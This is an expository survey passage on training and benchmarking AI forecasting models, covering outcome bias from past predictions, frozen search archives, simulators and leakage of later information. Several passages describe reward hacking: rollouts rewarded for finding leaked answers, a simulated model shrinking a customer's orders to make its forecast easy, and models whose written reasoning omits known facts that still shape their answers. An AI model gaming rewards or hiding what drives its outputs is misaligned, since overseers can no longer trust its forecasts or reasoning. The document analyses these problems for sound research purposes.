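Randomness is the safest of these foundations because the other two require assumptions about the shape of the effects. For example, the jump at a threshold measures the alert's effect on patients with scores near 70. Applying that estimate to a patient with a score of 95 requires assuming that the alert has the same effect on everyone. Economists call the comparison of patients just above and just below a threshold a regression discontinuity design, and *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts it to hospital scores that change over time. Because the outcomes of earlier patients alter the model or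 the threshold for later ones, the analysis has to track the risk each version would have assigned to each patient. It also assumes that doctors do not adjust a patient's data to get the treatment they want.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their results on census data about income, with simulated effects of predictions on outcomes. When one of the three conditions held, a model that took the old prediction as an extra input also worked well under a new predictor. When none held, adding the old prediction made the results worse. Including old forecasts in the training data is therefore not enough to correct the bias.

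They also calculate the cost of ignoring the effect. In the linear model from the first section, where b is the strength of influence, the mean squared error it adds is

b² × the average of (new prediction − old prediction)²

With b = 0.3 and old and new predictions that typically differ by 0.2, the resulting probabilities are off by about six percentage points. The error is zero if the new model makes the same predictions as the old one and grows as their predictions diverge, which is a problem for anyone who retrains a model to change its predictions.

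### Scoring forecasts about actions that nobody takes

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to pay experts for advice. In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each available action, and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose which action to take. Only forecasts about the chosen action can be scored, because the other actions are never taken.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how this rewards lying. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to take part agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a one-third chance. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the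 expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert falsely says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert earns an expected 0.22 for correcting the solar forecast.

The remedy is to choose at random, with some chance for every action, and to divide each score by the probability of the action:

S(a, o) = s(pₐ, o) / dₐ

Here a is the chosen action, o is its outcome, pₐ is the forecast for that action, s is an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule, and dₐ is the probability with which the decision maker chose a. In the expected score, the dₐ in the denominator cancels the probability that the action is chosen. This leaves the sum of the ordinary expected scores for all actions, as if the company had tried every one, so the expert can no longer gain by steering the choice. In the example, the honest expert now expects 0.22,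 and the one who lies about wind expects −0.10, because the false forecast lowers the score by 0.32 on average.

This is the same inverse-probability weighting the hospital used, but the company uses it to correct an incentive rather than an estimate. Both uses require every action to have some chance of being chosen. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proves that if some action has no chance of being chosen, no scoring rule can make honesty strictly the best policy in such a market. The forecast for that action would go untested, like the false traffic warning in the first section.

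The division also makes the scores erratic. The table shows the honest expert's score for different chances that the company chooses solar. The score is zero whenever the company chooses wind.

| Chance of choosing solar | Score if the company chooses solar | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.3 or −1.3 | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| 10% | +6.7 or −6.7 | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| 1% | +67 or −67 | 0.22 | 6.7 |

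The average payment is the same whether an action has a 1% or a 50% chance of being taken, but measuring it equally well takes about 50 times as many rounds at 1%. If the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero, dividing by it can make payments arbitrarily large, so the decision maker's possible loss has no limit. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) notes that in machine learning, arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

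Few decision makers would agree to such a lottery. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a manager who has just learned which of two developers is slower cannot credibly promise to sometimes hire that one. Several proposals avoid the lottery. The company can ask a single expert to recommend an action and pay the expert a share of the profit, but it then gets only a recommendation, not a full set of forecasts. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) scores experts on how well they predict separate evidence that the decision maker already holds, so the score doesn't depend on the choice. Hudson makes two or more predictors compete in a zero-sum game, where any gain from steering the decision goes equally to the rivals.

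Training on recorded decisions removes the incentive to steer those decisions, because they have already been made, but it leaves gaps in the data. A question such as "If the central bank cuts rates in June, will inflation exceed 3% by December?" has a recorded answer only if the bank did cut. Central banks tend to cut when they expect inflation to stay low, so a model trained on such questions learns about inflation after cuts that seemed safe. It may then underestimate inflation after a cut that the bank would never have made.

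### Sorting questions by what the old output could change

A designer can test for this bias by applying the independence condition to the old system instead of the new one, asking whether the outcome would have had the same distribution if the old forecast, score or alert had been different. If it would have, the record needs no correction for the old output.

A forecast can affect one recorded outcome of an event and not another. The official forecast of a hurricane did not change where it made landfall, so a model can safely learn from recorded hurricane tracks, but it did change the number of deaths, because people evacuated. A model trained on death tolls learns how deadly hurricanes are when people receive warnings, so it would be dangerous to treat its low predictions as a reason not to warn them.

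For most questions, the designer only needs to ask who saw the old output before the outcome was settled, and whether any of them could have changed that outcome. Nobody could have done so if the forecast stayed in a researcher's files, or if it was a published forecast of the temperature in Dallas. A doctor who saw a risk score on a screen could have, unless there was no treatment to offer. The designer should also ask whether past human decisions of the kind the new model will inform could have changed the outcome, since the surgical patients' records would have been just as misleading if doctors had given the drug without an alert.

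A record that fails the test can still be useful. If the old system stays in place and people keep reacting to it as before, the recorded risk is the risk patients will face. If the new model will replace the old system, the designer needs logged outputs and known probabilities of treatment, or has to leave out the questions that depend on that record.

Comparing records from before and after the old system's launch can partially check whether it influenced outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the distribution of outcomes, and was therefore useless for making decisions. For a designer, stable calibration is therefore evidence that the model did not contaminate the records. A loss of calibration is harder to interpret, because the population or the standard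 of care may have changed at the same time.

An experiment gives a clearer answer. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning yes-or-no predictions at random and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. They derive the minimum size of each group for a standard significance test at the 5% level:

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Here α₀ and α₁ are the probabilities of the event after each prediction. If one prediction leads to a risk of 40% and the other to 10%, as in the surgical example, the test needs at least 16 patients per group. If the risks are 40% and 38%, it needs about 4,600 per group. At these minimum sizes, the test would still miss the effect about half the time, because the expected difference only just reaches significance. Few hospitals would give thousands of patients random predictions, so for small effects the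 designer usually has to rely on knowing who read the old output and what they could do in response.

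## Letting the model work inside a frozen archive or a restored state

In the training systems described so far, someone else gathered the evidence, so no reward depended on the model finding it. With a frozen archive, the model does its own research by searching a stored collection of old documents and choosing what to read. It then forecasts an event whose outcome the trainers have already recorded. These outcomes still carry any bias left by earlier forecasts and decisions.

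### What the trainers freeze

Live web pages change. A preview of a football match can become a match report at the same address and under the same date, so an archive has to keep the text of the preview.

Every document also needs a fixed date, because the search tool filters by date. Forecast-Dojo takes the date from publication data stored in the page or, if there is none, from the time a web crawler saved the page. In *HINDCAST*, a separate project, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments and enforced the date limit inside the database, so a model that requests a comment from after the limit gets nothing back, even if it gives the comment's exact identifier.

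The ranking of search results is easier to overlook. Suppose the question, posed in March, is whether an obscure company will go bankrupt by June. After the bankruptcy, thousands of people look up pages about the old warning signs, and a search engine may start ranking those pages first. The pages all date from before March, but their order reveals the answer. FABench, the benchmark in Wang, Wang and Deng's *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), avoids this by calculating its archive's ranking only from documents older than the forecast date. An earlier benchmark, BTF-2, kept its pages offline but ranked them using live Google searches, and its developers acknowledge the possible leak.

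When the documents, dates and ranking are held constant, the same query returns the same results in every rollout. The model still chooses its queries, which articles to open, which calculations to run and when to stop, so two rollouts on the same question can end up with quite different evidence.

The outcome must now be independent of the model's searches as well as its answers, and it is, because the event ended before the search began. The model also works on a copy, so nothing it does in one rollout changes what it finds in the next.

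### Forecasting the same event on several dates

Forecast-Dojo contains 1,568 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Ye and colleagues use 1,338 of them for training and 230 later ones for testing. The model revisits each event on several dates and can see more articles each time. The number of dates is roughly the square root of the number of available days, but at least three and at most ten. Without this rule, long-running events would supply most of the training examples.

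The choice of events could introduce bias. Ye and colleagues leave out events that the archive covers poorly and events where the market was already nearly certain of the actual result. Taken literally, the rule about certainty keeps the upsets. If 100 markets stood at 97% and three of the events failed to happen, the rule would remove the 97 that happened and keep the other three. A model trained on what remains could learn to give strong favorites too low a probability. The independence condition doesn't prevent this, because the distortion comes from the trainers' choice of questions and not from the model's answers. How much it matters depends on how many events the rule removed.

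All 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested forecast better with the research tools than without them. GPT-5.5's Brier score, summed over the answer options, improved from 0.698 to 0.564. With tools, the average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's schedule to 0.606 in the last third, while forecasts without tools stayed near 0.77 throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score of the models, 0.546, but market prices on the same dates scored 0.498. Traders can use information outside the archive, so part of this gap may come from missing articles rather than poor judgment.

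In another experiment, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters learned to imitate the research of a larger Qwen model on the training events. Its tool calls rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per forecast, and its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749. Most of that improvement only brought it level with spreading probability evenly over the options, which scores 0.771.

### Rewarding the search along with the answer

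In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues use the same archive for reinforcement learning. They train GLM-4.5-Air, a model released in July 2025, on 1,028 events with forecast dates from August 2025 onwards. The model forecasts most events on several dates, which gives 3,965 tasks. The reward is based on the Brier score of the final forecast but applies to the whole rollout, so training also makes the queries that led to a good forecast more likely.

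Training lowered the model's Brier score on the 230 test events from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of correct top choices from 41.6% to 50.5%. A version trained on only one date per event reached 0.668 with the same number of rollouts per update. The advantage of training on several dates was largest, at 0.072, when more than two weeks remained, and shrank to 0.017 in the last three days.

But the 3,965 tasks contain only 1,028 outcomes, so an event that ends in a fluke counts against sensible forecasts almost four times on average. Ye and colleagues also trained a version that carries a notebook from one date to the next. It did slightly worse, at 0.630, perhaps because the reward on each date gives the model no credit for notes that help it on later dates.

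Their comparison with OpenForecaster, which trains a model on articles retrieved in advance, supports the earlier worry about prepared evidence. GLM-4.5-Air trained this way made 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4. It scored 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, worse than the untrained model, but it improved on another benchmark, FutureX.

### Missed articles and misjudged ones

A forecaster with a search tool can go wrong by not finding the important article or by drawing the wrong conclusion from what it found. Ye and colleagues separate these errors with three probabilities. Let q be the best probability that all the articles available on the forecast date could support, h the best probability that the articles the model actually read could support, and p the probability it states. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the average loss compared with a perfect user of the archive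 is

average of (q − h)² + average of (h − p)²

The left-hand term is the information gap, and the right-hand term is the reporting gap. They add up exactly because h is the average of q over everything the unread articles might contain. This assumes that nothing the model reads contains information about the outcome from after the forecast date.

In the earlier example, one more search would have improved the expected score from 0.21 to 0.085, so skipping it creates an information gap of 0.125. If the model also answers 50% when its evidence supports 30%, it adds a reporting gap of 0.2², or 0.04. Adding both gaps to 0.085 gives 0.25, the score that always answering 50% should get.

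The reward reflects only the total, so it can't show which gap shrank. Ye and colleagues therefore saved the articles the model found before and after training, and gave both collections to several models without search tools. The table shows the resulting Brier scores.

| Model reading the articles | No articles | Articles found by the untrained model | Articles found by AlphaBet |
|---|---|---|---|
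| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Training in the archive taught AlphaBet to search slightly better. The articles it found helped every reader, including two models from other companies, by 0.011 to 0.016. When both read the same articles, AlphaBet beat its untrained version by about 0.06, so roughly four fifths of the improvement in this test came from better probabilities. More than half of that share was present even with no articles to read, so it probably reflects general habits, such as a better sense of how often things happen.

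### How dividing by the standard deviation moves the target

AlphaBet uses GRPO without the division by the standard deviation that favored overconfident answers in the earlier example. Ye and colleagues derive where this division pulls the model, for any number of options. In a large group of rollouts that have read the same evidence, training moves the forecast towards

q̃(k) = [q(k) / σ(k)] / Σⱼ [q(j) / σ(j)]

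Here q(k) is the probability of option k given that evidence, and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the rollouts' scores if option k happens. (GRPO adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) If the scores vary more under one option than under another, dividing by σ shrinks the updates from that option, as if it happened less often than it does.

With the standard deviations from that example, where the event had a 25% chance, the formula gives 0.25/0.71 divided by (0.25/0.71 + 0.75/0.42), or about 16%. Training would pull the model's forecast from the correct 25% towards 16%, and the target would move again as the model's answers changed. With other patterns of scores, dividing by the standard deviation can instead flatten a forecast or shift probability between options.

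Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division. With the division, both the Brier score and the logarithmic score got worse as training went on, regardless of which one was used as the reward. The share of correct top choices stayed about the same, so tracking only that share would not have revealed the problem.

### Searching the filtered web instead

An archive contains only what somebody collected. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let their model search the live web to forecast 2,113 Polymarket questions that already have outcomes. Filters reject pages that contain information from after the forecast date, which is hard to do reliably. As with an archive, the model can't change the outcomes, but the evidence isn't frozen. The same query can return different pages next week, so repeating the training would not give the model the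 same material.

The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, can take up to ten steps and run up to three searches per question. Its reward is one minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if it submits no answer. An answer of 50% always gets 0.75, so the model can always get a higher reward by answering than by giving up, and the share of rollouts with an answer rose from 79% to nearly 100%. The calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

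Search attempts fell from an average of 3.8 per rollout before training to 2.25 after it. The limit was three searches, so the untrained model must often have kept trying to search after reaching it. When a search returns nothing or the filter removes the results, the trained model searches again less often and reasons from the information it already has.

Afifi and colleagues see this as discipline, but one of the rollouts they print suggests another reading. In it, the trained model has to forecast whether Donald Trump will have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The model tries to open a Wikipedia article and a page of the American Iranian Council, and the filter rejects both. One of its searches returns a single article, from August 2024, which is nearly two years old. The model still makes a good forecast, giving a 20% chance to a meeting that does not take place.

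A model whose searches often fail in a frozen archive learns, correctly, that searching again rarely helps there. On the live web, where pages missing from the archive would open, the same habit could leave useful evidence unread, so fewer searches are an improvement only if the skipped ones would have found nothing. In FABench, Wang and colleagues found that models that read more pages per question gained more from research, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across eight models.

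The accuracy results are also modest. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 (lower is better), marginally ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and clearly ahead of three other commercial models. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any of these models, and market prices scored 0.189. The questions were difficult because Afifi and colleagues kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%. Even so, the training seems to have taught the model to finish its work and state more sensible probabilities, but not to predict events better than a constant answer of 50%.

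### What changes on the live web

A model that trains in an archive will usually have to search the live web later, with a different search engine and different pages. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) show in *ForecastGym* how much this difference can matter. Every two days, they sent planned queries about 150 open questions to four commercial search services and stored the results. Once the events were over, they replayed the stored results to several models.

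For the same question on the same day, the search services returned largely different pages, and four in five URLs came from only one service. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.212 with results from Parallel and 0.255 with results from Serper, which passes on Google's ranking. This 0.043 difference is larger than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of four models that read identical results. Most of the difference came from Serper, as the other three services were within 0.006 of one another. Changing the search service therefore often has little effect on the score, but sometimes worsens it more than choosing a weaker model does.

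ForecastGym freezes the search results, so it preserves the exact ranking that a real service produced at the time. But models can read only the results of queries that another program wrote during the collection, so ForecastGym could not teach a model to choose its own queries. In Forecast-Dojo the model can search for anything, but it adapts to a ranking that no commercial service provides.

Tao and colleagues also gave a language model the outcomes and asked it why the forecasting models had done much worse than the market in some cases. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models never saw as to information they misjudged. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 sales in the first week. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. The useful information was in sales-tracking data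 missing from the search results. The diagnosis may be biased by hindsight, but cases like this one are hard to explain as bad reasoning.

FABench compares an archive with the web. Its 287 yes-or-no questions all have the forecast date July 1, 2026. The archive holds 20.1 million saved news pages and 684 old versions of Wikipedia articles. The web setting uses live search with page screening. Wang and colleagues report the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier). Higher scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 50.

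| Model | No tools | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

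On average, the archive alone gave about four fifths of the gain from using both sources. The difference between using both sources and using either one alone was not statistically clear for any of the models. A large news archive therefore seems a fair substitute for the web on many questions.

The archive is a poor substitute for web search in technology, health and culture. It improved the average score by 1.7 to 3.5 points, depending on the field, while adding web search raised the gain to between 4.0 and 6.3 points. Questions in these fields often ask whether a product launch, drug approval or film opening will happen on schedule. The best evidence tends to be on the websites of companies and regulators, which a news crawler may never visit. A model trained only in a news archive would get little practice with such pages.

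Searching an archive with poor coverage can also harm forecasts. In HINDCAST, searching the Reddit archive improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models, but Ye and colleagues found that the benefit was concentrated in events that Reddit users had discussed substantively beforehand. Where the archive held only speculation, searching made the forecasts worse.

Wang and colleagues criticize the choice of questions in HINDCAST, which kept only markets where the posts strongly supported the side that later won. HINDCAST is a test, but training on questions chosen this way would be risky because the search results would nearly always support the correct answer, so training would not reward the model for learning when to distrust them.

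### Recorded traffic and simulated customers

An archive never reacts to the model. This is harmless when the model only reads, but some tasks require it to act, and other people would normally respond to its actions. For example, when self-driving software is tested on recorded traffic, the other drivers in the recording don't respond to how it drives.

In *NAVSIM* (2024), the driving software receives camera images and other sensor data from a real moment in traffic and plans a path for the next four seconds. A program then moves the car along this path, which the software cannot revise, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. Hitting a moving road user or leaving the road normally brings the score to zero. Otherwise the score depends on progress, safety margins and comfort.

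Like the outcome in forecasting, the recorded traffic is the same whatever the software plans. The test therefore takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, but it is unrealistic whenever other drivers would have responded. If the car pulls out in front of a van, the recorded van drives on as though the road were empty, while a real driver might have braked. *NAVSIM* warns that a high score on its test doesn't always mean a high score in an interactive simulation. A survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), classifies the test as open-loop, meaning the software gets no feedback from its actions.

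For the next version, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues prepared artificial camera images from positions near the recorded path (*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). The software plans once from the real images and once from each artificial position, and positions closer to where the first plan ended count for more. Across 83 driving programs, the combined score accounted for 80% of the variation in scores from an interactive simulation, compared with 70% for a single plan. Other vehicles now follow a simple rule for reacting to the car, so the new version is no longer purely a recording, though pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements.

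One of their tests shows how little a recording can cover. A driving program trained only on real recordings scored 62.3 with real images and 61.0 with artificial images of the same moments, so the artificial images did little harm. But it scored 44.2 from nearby positions where the human driver had never been, because it planned badly once the car was off the recorded path.

Unlike a frozen archive, a restorable simulator reacts to what the model does, and the trainers can return it to an earlier state. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes SMB Bench, which simulates 90 days at a fruit and vegetable wholesaler. Each morning, a language model reads the sales records, orders stock and decides whether to fill gaps in deliveries with expensive emergency purchases. If restaurants receive too little, they order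 less in the following weeks, but emergency purchases use up cash that the wholesaler needs for later stock.

For training, Bansal and colleagues pick a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an old run and replay the run up to that point. The model continues from there four times, with the same history and the same later random events. A continuation gets a reward of 1 if it completes the quarter with more profit than the old run, and 0 otherwise. The table shows four continuations from the morning of day 60 in an old run that had lost $3,632 over the quarter.

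| Stock ordered on days 60–62 | Undelivered orders, days 60–89 | Result for the quarter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,364 kg | 19.4 kg | −$2,725 | 1 |
| 956 kg | 29.5 kg | −$2,883 | 1 |
| 667 kg | 109.7 kg | −$3,725 | 0 |
| 642 kg | 60.0 kg | −$3,737 | 0 |

Every continuation had the same luck and starting position, so any difference in profit comes from what the model did. At a business it had not seen in training, the trained model stopped protecting its customers' deliveries 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model. It still lost $4,495 per quarter, while the untrained model lost $5,984, but this difference is too uncertain to count as a clear gain.

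Restoring the state does not stop the model's actions from changing its score. Here they are supposed to change it, because the task is to earn a profit, but this would be a problem if the task were to forecast. If the model ran the wholesaler and also had to predict how much a restaurant would order in the final week, it could make that order small and easy to predict by delivering less than the restaurant ordered in earlier weeks. In this simulator, three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short reduce a customer's orders by about two thirds.

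The model could do this in all four continuations, and training would reinforce the ones in which it did. The outcome would then depend on the model's actions within the episode, which breaks the independence condition no matter how often the trainers restore the morning's state.

They could restore the condition by taking the outcome from a separate run of the same morning in which a fixed rule places the orders. Every forecast would then be scored against the same outcome, whatever the model did in its own copy. But the model would learn how customers behave when the fixed rule places the orders, which is the same off-policy bias as in the hospital records.

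## Later information that leaks into old questions

When a model trains on a past event, later news reports already contain the answer, and the model's own training text may too. Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model before it answers. This doesn't break the independence condition, because a model that finds the result of an old election still can't change it. But the model can then earn reward by finding or recalling the result instead of forecasting it.

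Suppose four rollouts forecast whether a merger will go through. Three read only old articles and answer 30%. The fourth finds a later report of the result, and answers 99% if the merger happened or 1% if it didn't. Under the Brier score, the fourth rollout beats the group's average by 0.37 in the first case and by 0.07 in the second. It scores better whichever way the merger goes, whereas an honest forecast comes out ahead only on average. Training therefore reinforces whatever search led to the report, even though no such report exists in live use.

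### What a date filter lets through

Most tests of forecasters on past events rely on a search engine's date filter or on the dates that pages report to exclude later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well date filters work. They took 393 questions from Metaculus, had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each, and collected about 100 pages per question from Google, with the filter set to the day the question opened. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded every page from 0 (nothing relevant from after the question opened) to 4 (reveals the answer).

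| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with major leakage on at least one page | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with the answer on at least one page | 41% | 55% |

The bottom two rows count a question if any of its roughly 100 pages leaks, so a model that reads five pages would find the answer less often. Over thousands of training rollouts, though, the reward favors the searches that do find it. The grades are fairly reliable. On 134 pages that people also graded, the grading model's grades matched theirs 76% of the time, and most mismatches were one grade apart.

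El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, all of which had at least one Google page revealing the answer. With only clean pages, about 74 per question, its Brier score was 0.242, nearly the same as the 0.244 it got without any pages. Giving it about five strongly leaking pages instead more than halved its error, to 0.108. The size of this gap is specific to questions with a known leak, and the same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times. Still, a reward based on such searches would mostly reinforce the use of leaked answers.

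The later information came in by four routes. One was pages that editors had updated without changing the address or date. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database from 2017 that its editors had updated through 2023. Another was newer material displayed around an old article. For the same question, the filter let through an article from 2016 with a list of related stories, one of which was about a launch in December 2023.

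Dates can also be wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023, which answered a question about whether the alliance would admit another country. The fourth route is through what a page leaves out. For a 2021 question about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a model could infer that there hadn't been one.

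Older questions leak more because people have had longer to edit the pages. About 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information when the date limit was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% for 2025. Recent questions leak too. When Tao and colleagues repeated ForecastGym's searches after the events of September 2026 had settled, the results practically revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite date filters.

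Even old, unchanged pages can leak information through today's search ranking, as in the earlier bankruptcy example. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020. One of the top results explained the Electoral College, which had little to do with that date until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology. They can't prove that later events caused these rankings, but it is hard to think of a better explanation. They suggest ranking pages with a simple word-matching formula or an older language model, though they accept that this may make the search results much worse.

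### Outcomes the model remembers

Keeping later information out of search results doesn't help if the model learned the answer in training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that is shown a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve. If its training data include commentary from the following year, it can use that commentary, rather than the statement, to predict that inflation will rise.

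Trainers usually avoid this by asking about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, but stated cutoffs are not exact. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has an official cutoff of October 2023, and it answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The date may have been a lucky guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. The model's release date is a safer limit, because the weights of a released model can't contain anything newer. Afifi and colleagues use only questions with forecast dates after their model's release window.

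Telling a model to ignore later facts it already knows doesn't prevent leakage. According to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a model may leave those facts out of its written reasoning while they still improve its Brier scores. Reading the reasoning is therefore not enough to rule out leakage.

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) deliberately gave a model such memories. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that news-style documents about past forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. With one document about a question, the first copy's Brier score was better than the second's by about 0.01. The difference grew to about 0.04 with 16 documents and 0.063 with 64.

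They also explain why a vague memory is worth so much. Suppose the memory moves an honest forecast p part of the way towards the outcome y:

p′ = (1 − w)p + wy

Here w is 0 if the model has memorized nothing about the outcome and 1 if it has memorized the answer. The leak multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − w, and so its Brier score by (1 − w)². If w is one half and the event happened, a forecast that would have been 30% without the leak becomes 65%, and its Brier score falls by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.12.

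Leaked information lowers the Brier score in proportion to what the score would have been without it, so it helps most when the outcome was a surprise. With 64 documents per question, the copy that had read the outcomes improved its score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. This is a problem for training, because a model should learn from surprising outcomes that a sensible forecast can fail. If it partly remembers those outcomes, it learns instead that bold forecasts succeed.

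Leakage through memory is also hard to detect. The usual check compares a model's performance on events before its cutoff with its performance on later ones. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. Four still did better on the earlier questions, relative to human forecasters. The models couldn't have memorized the outcomes, but they knew more about the months close to their cutoffs. With a stricter method, which compared GPT-5.5 with live forecasts by related models, Zhang and Stadie found that its scores suddenly worsened by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. They read this as a sign of leakage, though that reading depends on the stated cutoff being right to within about a month.

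Training on past events also teaches a model outcomes that can help it answer questions about earlier events. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that trains on a question about who won an election and later gets one about who won the primaries, which it can now partly answer by deduction. Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but the model has then already learned the outcomes of events shortly before each question, so it practices forecasting only a short way ahead.

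### Questions chosen after the outcome

A model with no memory of an event and no search tool can still get a hint about the outcome from being asked about it. Suppose trainers in 2026 collect 100 old questions about whether something will happen before 2036. Ten of the events have already happened, so the recorded answer to those ten questions is yes. The other 90 questions are still undecided and have no recorded answer. A model trained on the ten learns to answer yes to questions with distant deadlines, although nobody knows yet how many of the 100 events will happen.

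Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025, on a question that already has an answer, can deduce that the answer is no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a data set published by Halawi and colleagues in 2024 had an answer only because the event had come early. At least 10% of the questions in the PROPHET benchmark were trivial for a similar reason.

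Questions written from news articles can give away their answers in a different way, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in Daily Oracle, a benchmark built this way, is about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this before the body was found. The developers add altered questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in them.

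Wang and colleagues note that over 40% of the questions selected for OpenForesight, a training set generated from news, contained the answer before its developers edited them. Their own benchmark, FABench, uses upcoming events taken from calendars, news and prediction markets from before the forecast date, but they acknowledge that whoever wrote some of its questions could see the outcomes.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This rule excludes all 100 questions about 2036, including the ten with an answer, and it also discards a lot of data.

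### Saved copies and blind reviewers

The best protection against leaking pages is a copy saved before the forecast date, since nobody can have added later news to it. FABench's archive uses this capture date. Forecast-Dojo gives priority to the publication date stored in the page, which is less safe because an article can keep its old date even if an editor added the outcome before the page was crawled. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which describes the training of OpenForecaster, allows for such mistakes by using only articles from at least a month before the question resolves. As a result, the model is never trained with news from the final month.

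*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) uses a commercial web snapshot in a test of engineering skill. When checked, the snapshot returned none of 1,100 items created after the date limit. In a review of the content, 3 of 300 searches for research papers and 1 of 300 for code libraries returned something too new or impossible to date. Its search ranking still slightly favored papers and software that became prominent later, about as much as live search does.

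One way to check for leaks is to compare a model's forecasts with prediction market prices. These prices are hard to beat, so a model that easily beats them has probably seen information the traders didn't have. On 150 Polymarket questions, a model with only a publication-date filter beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score. With the snapshot, it matched the market. This is strong evidence that the date filter let later information through. The evidence that the snapshot kept it out is weaker, because many models do worse than the market when nothing leaks, and a mediocre forecaster with a small leak could also match it.

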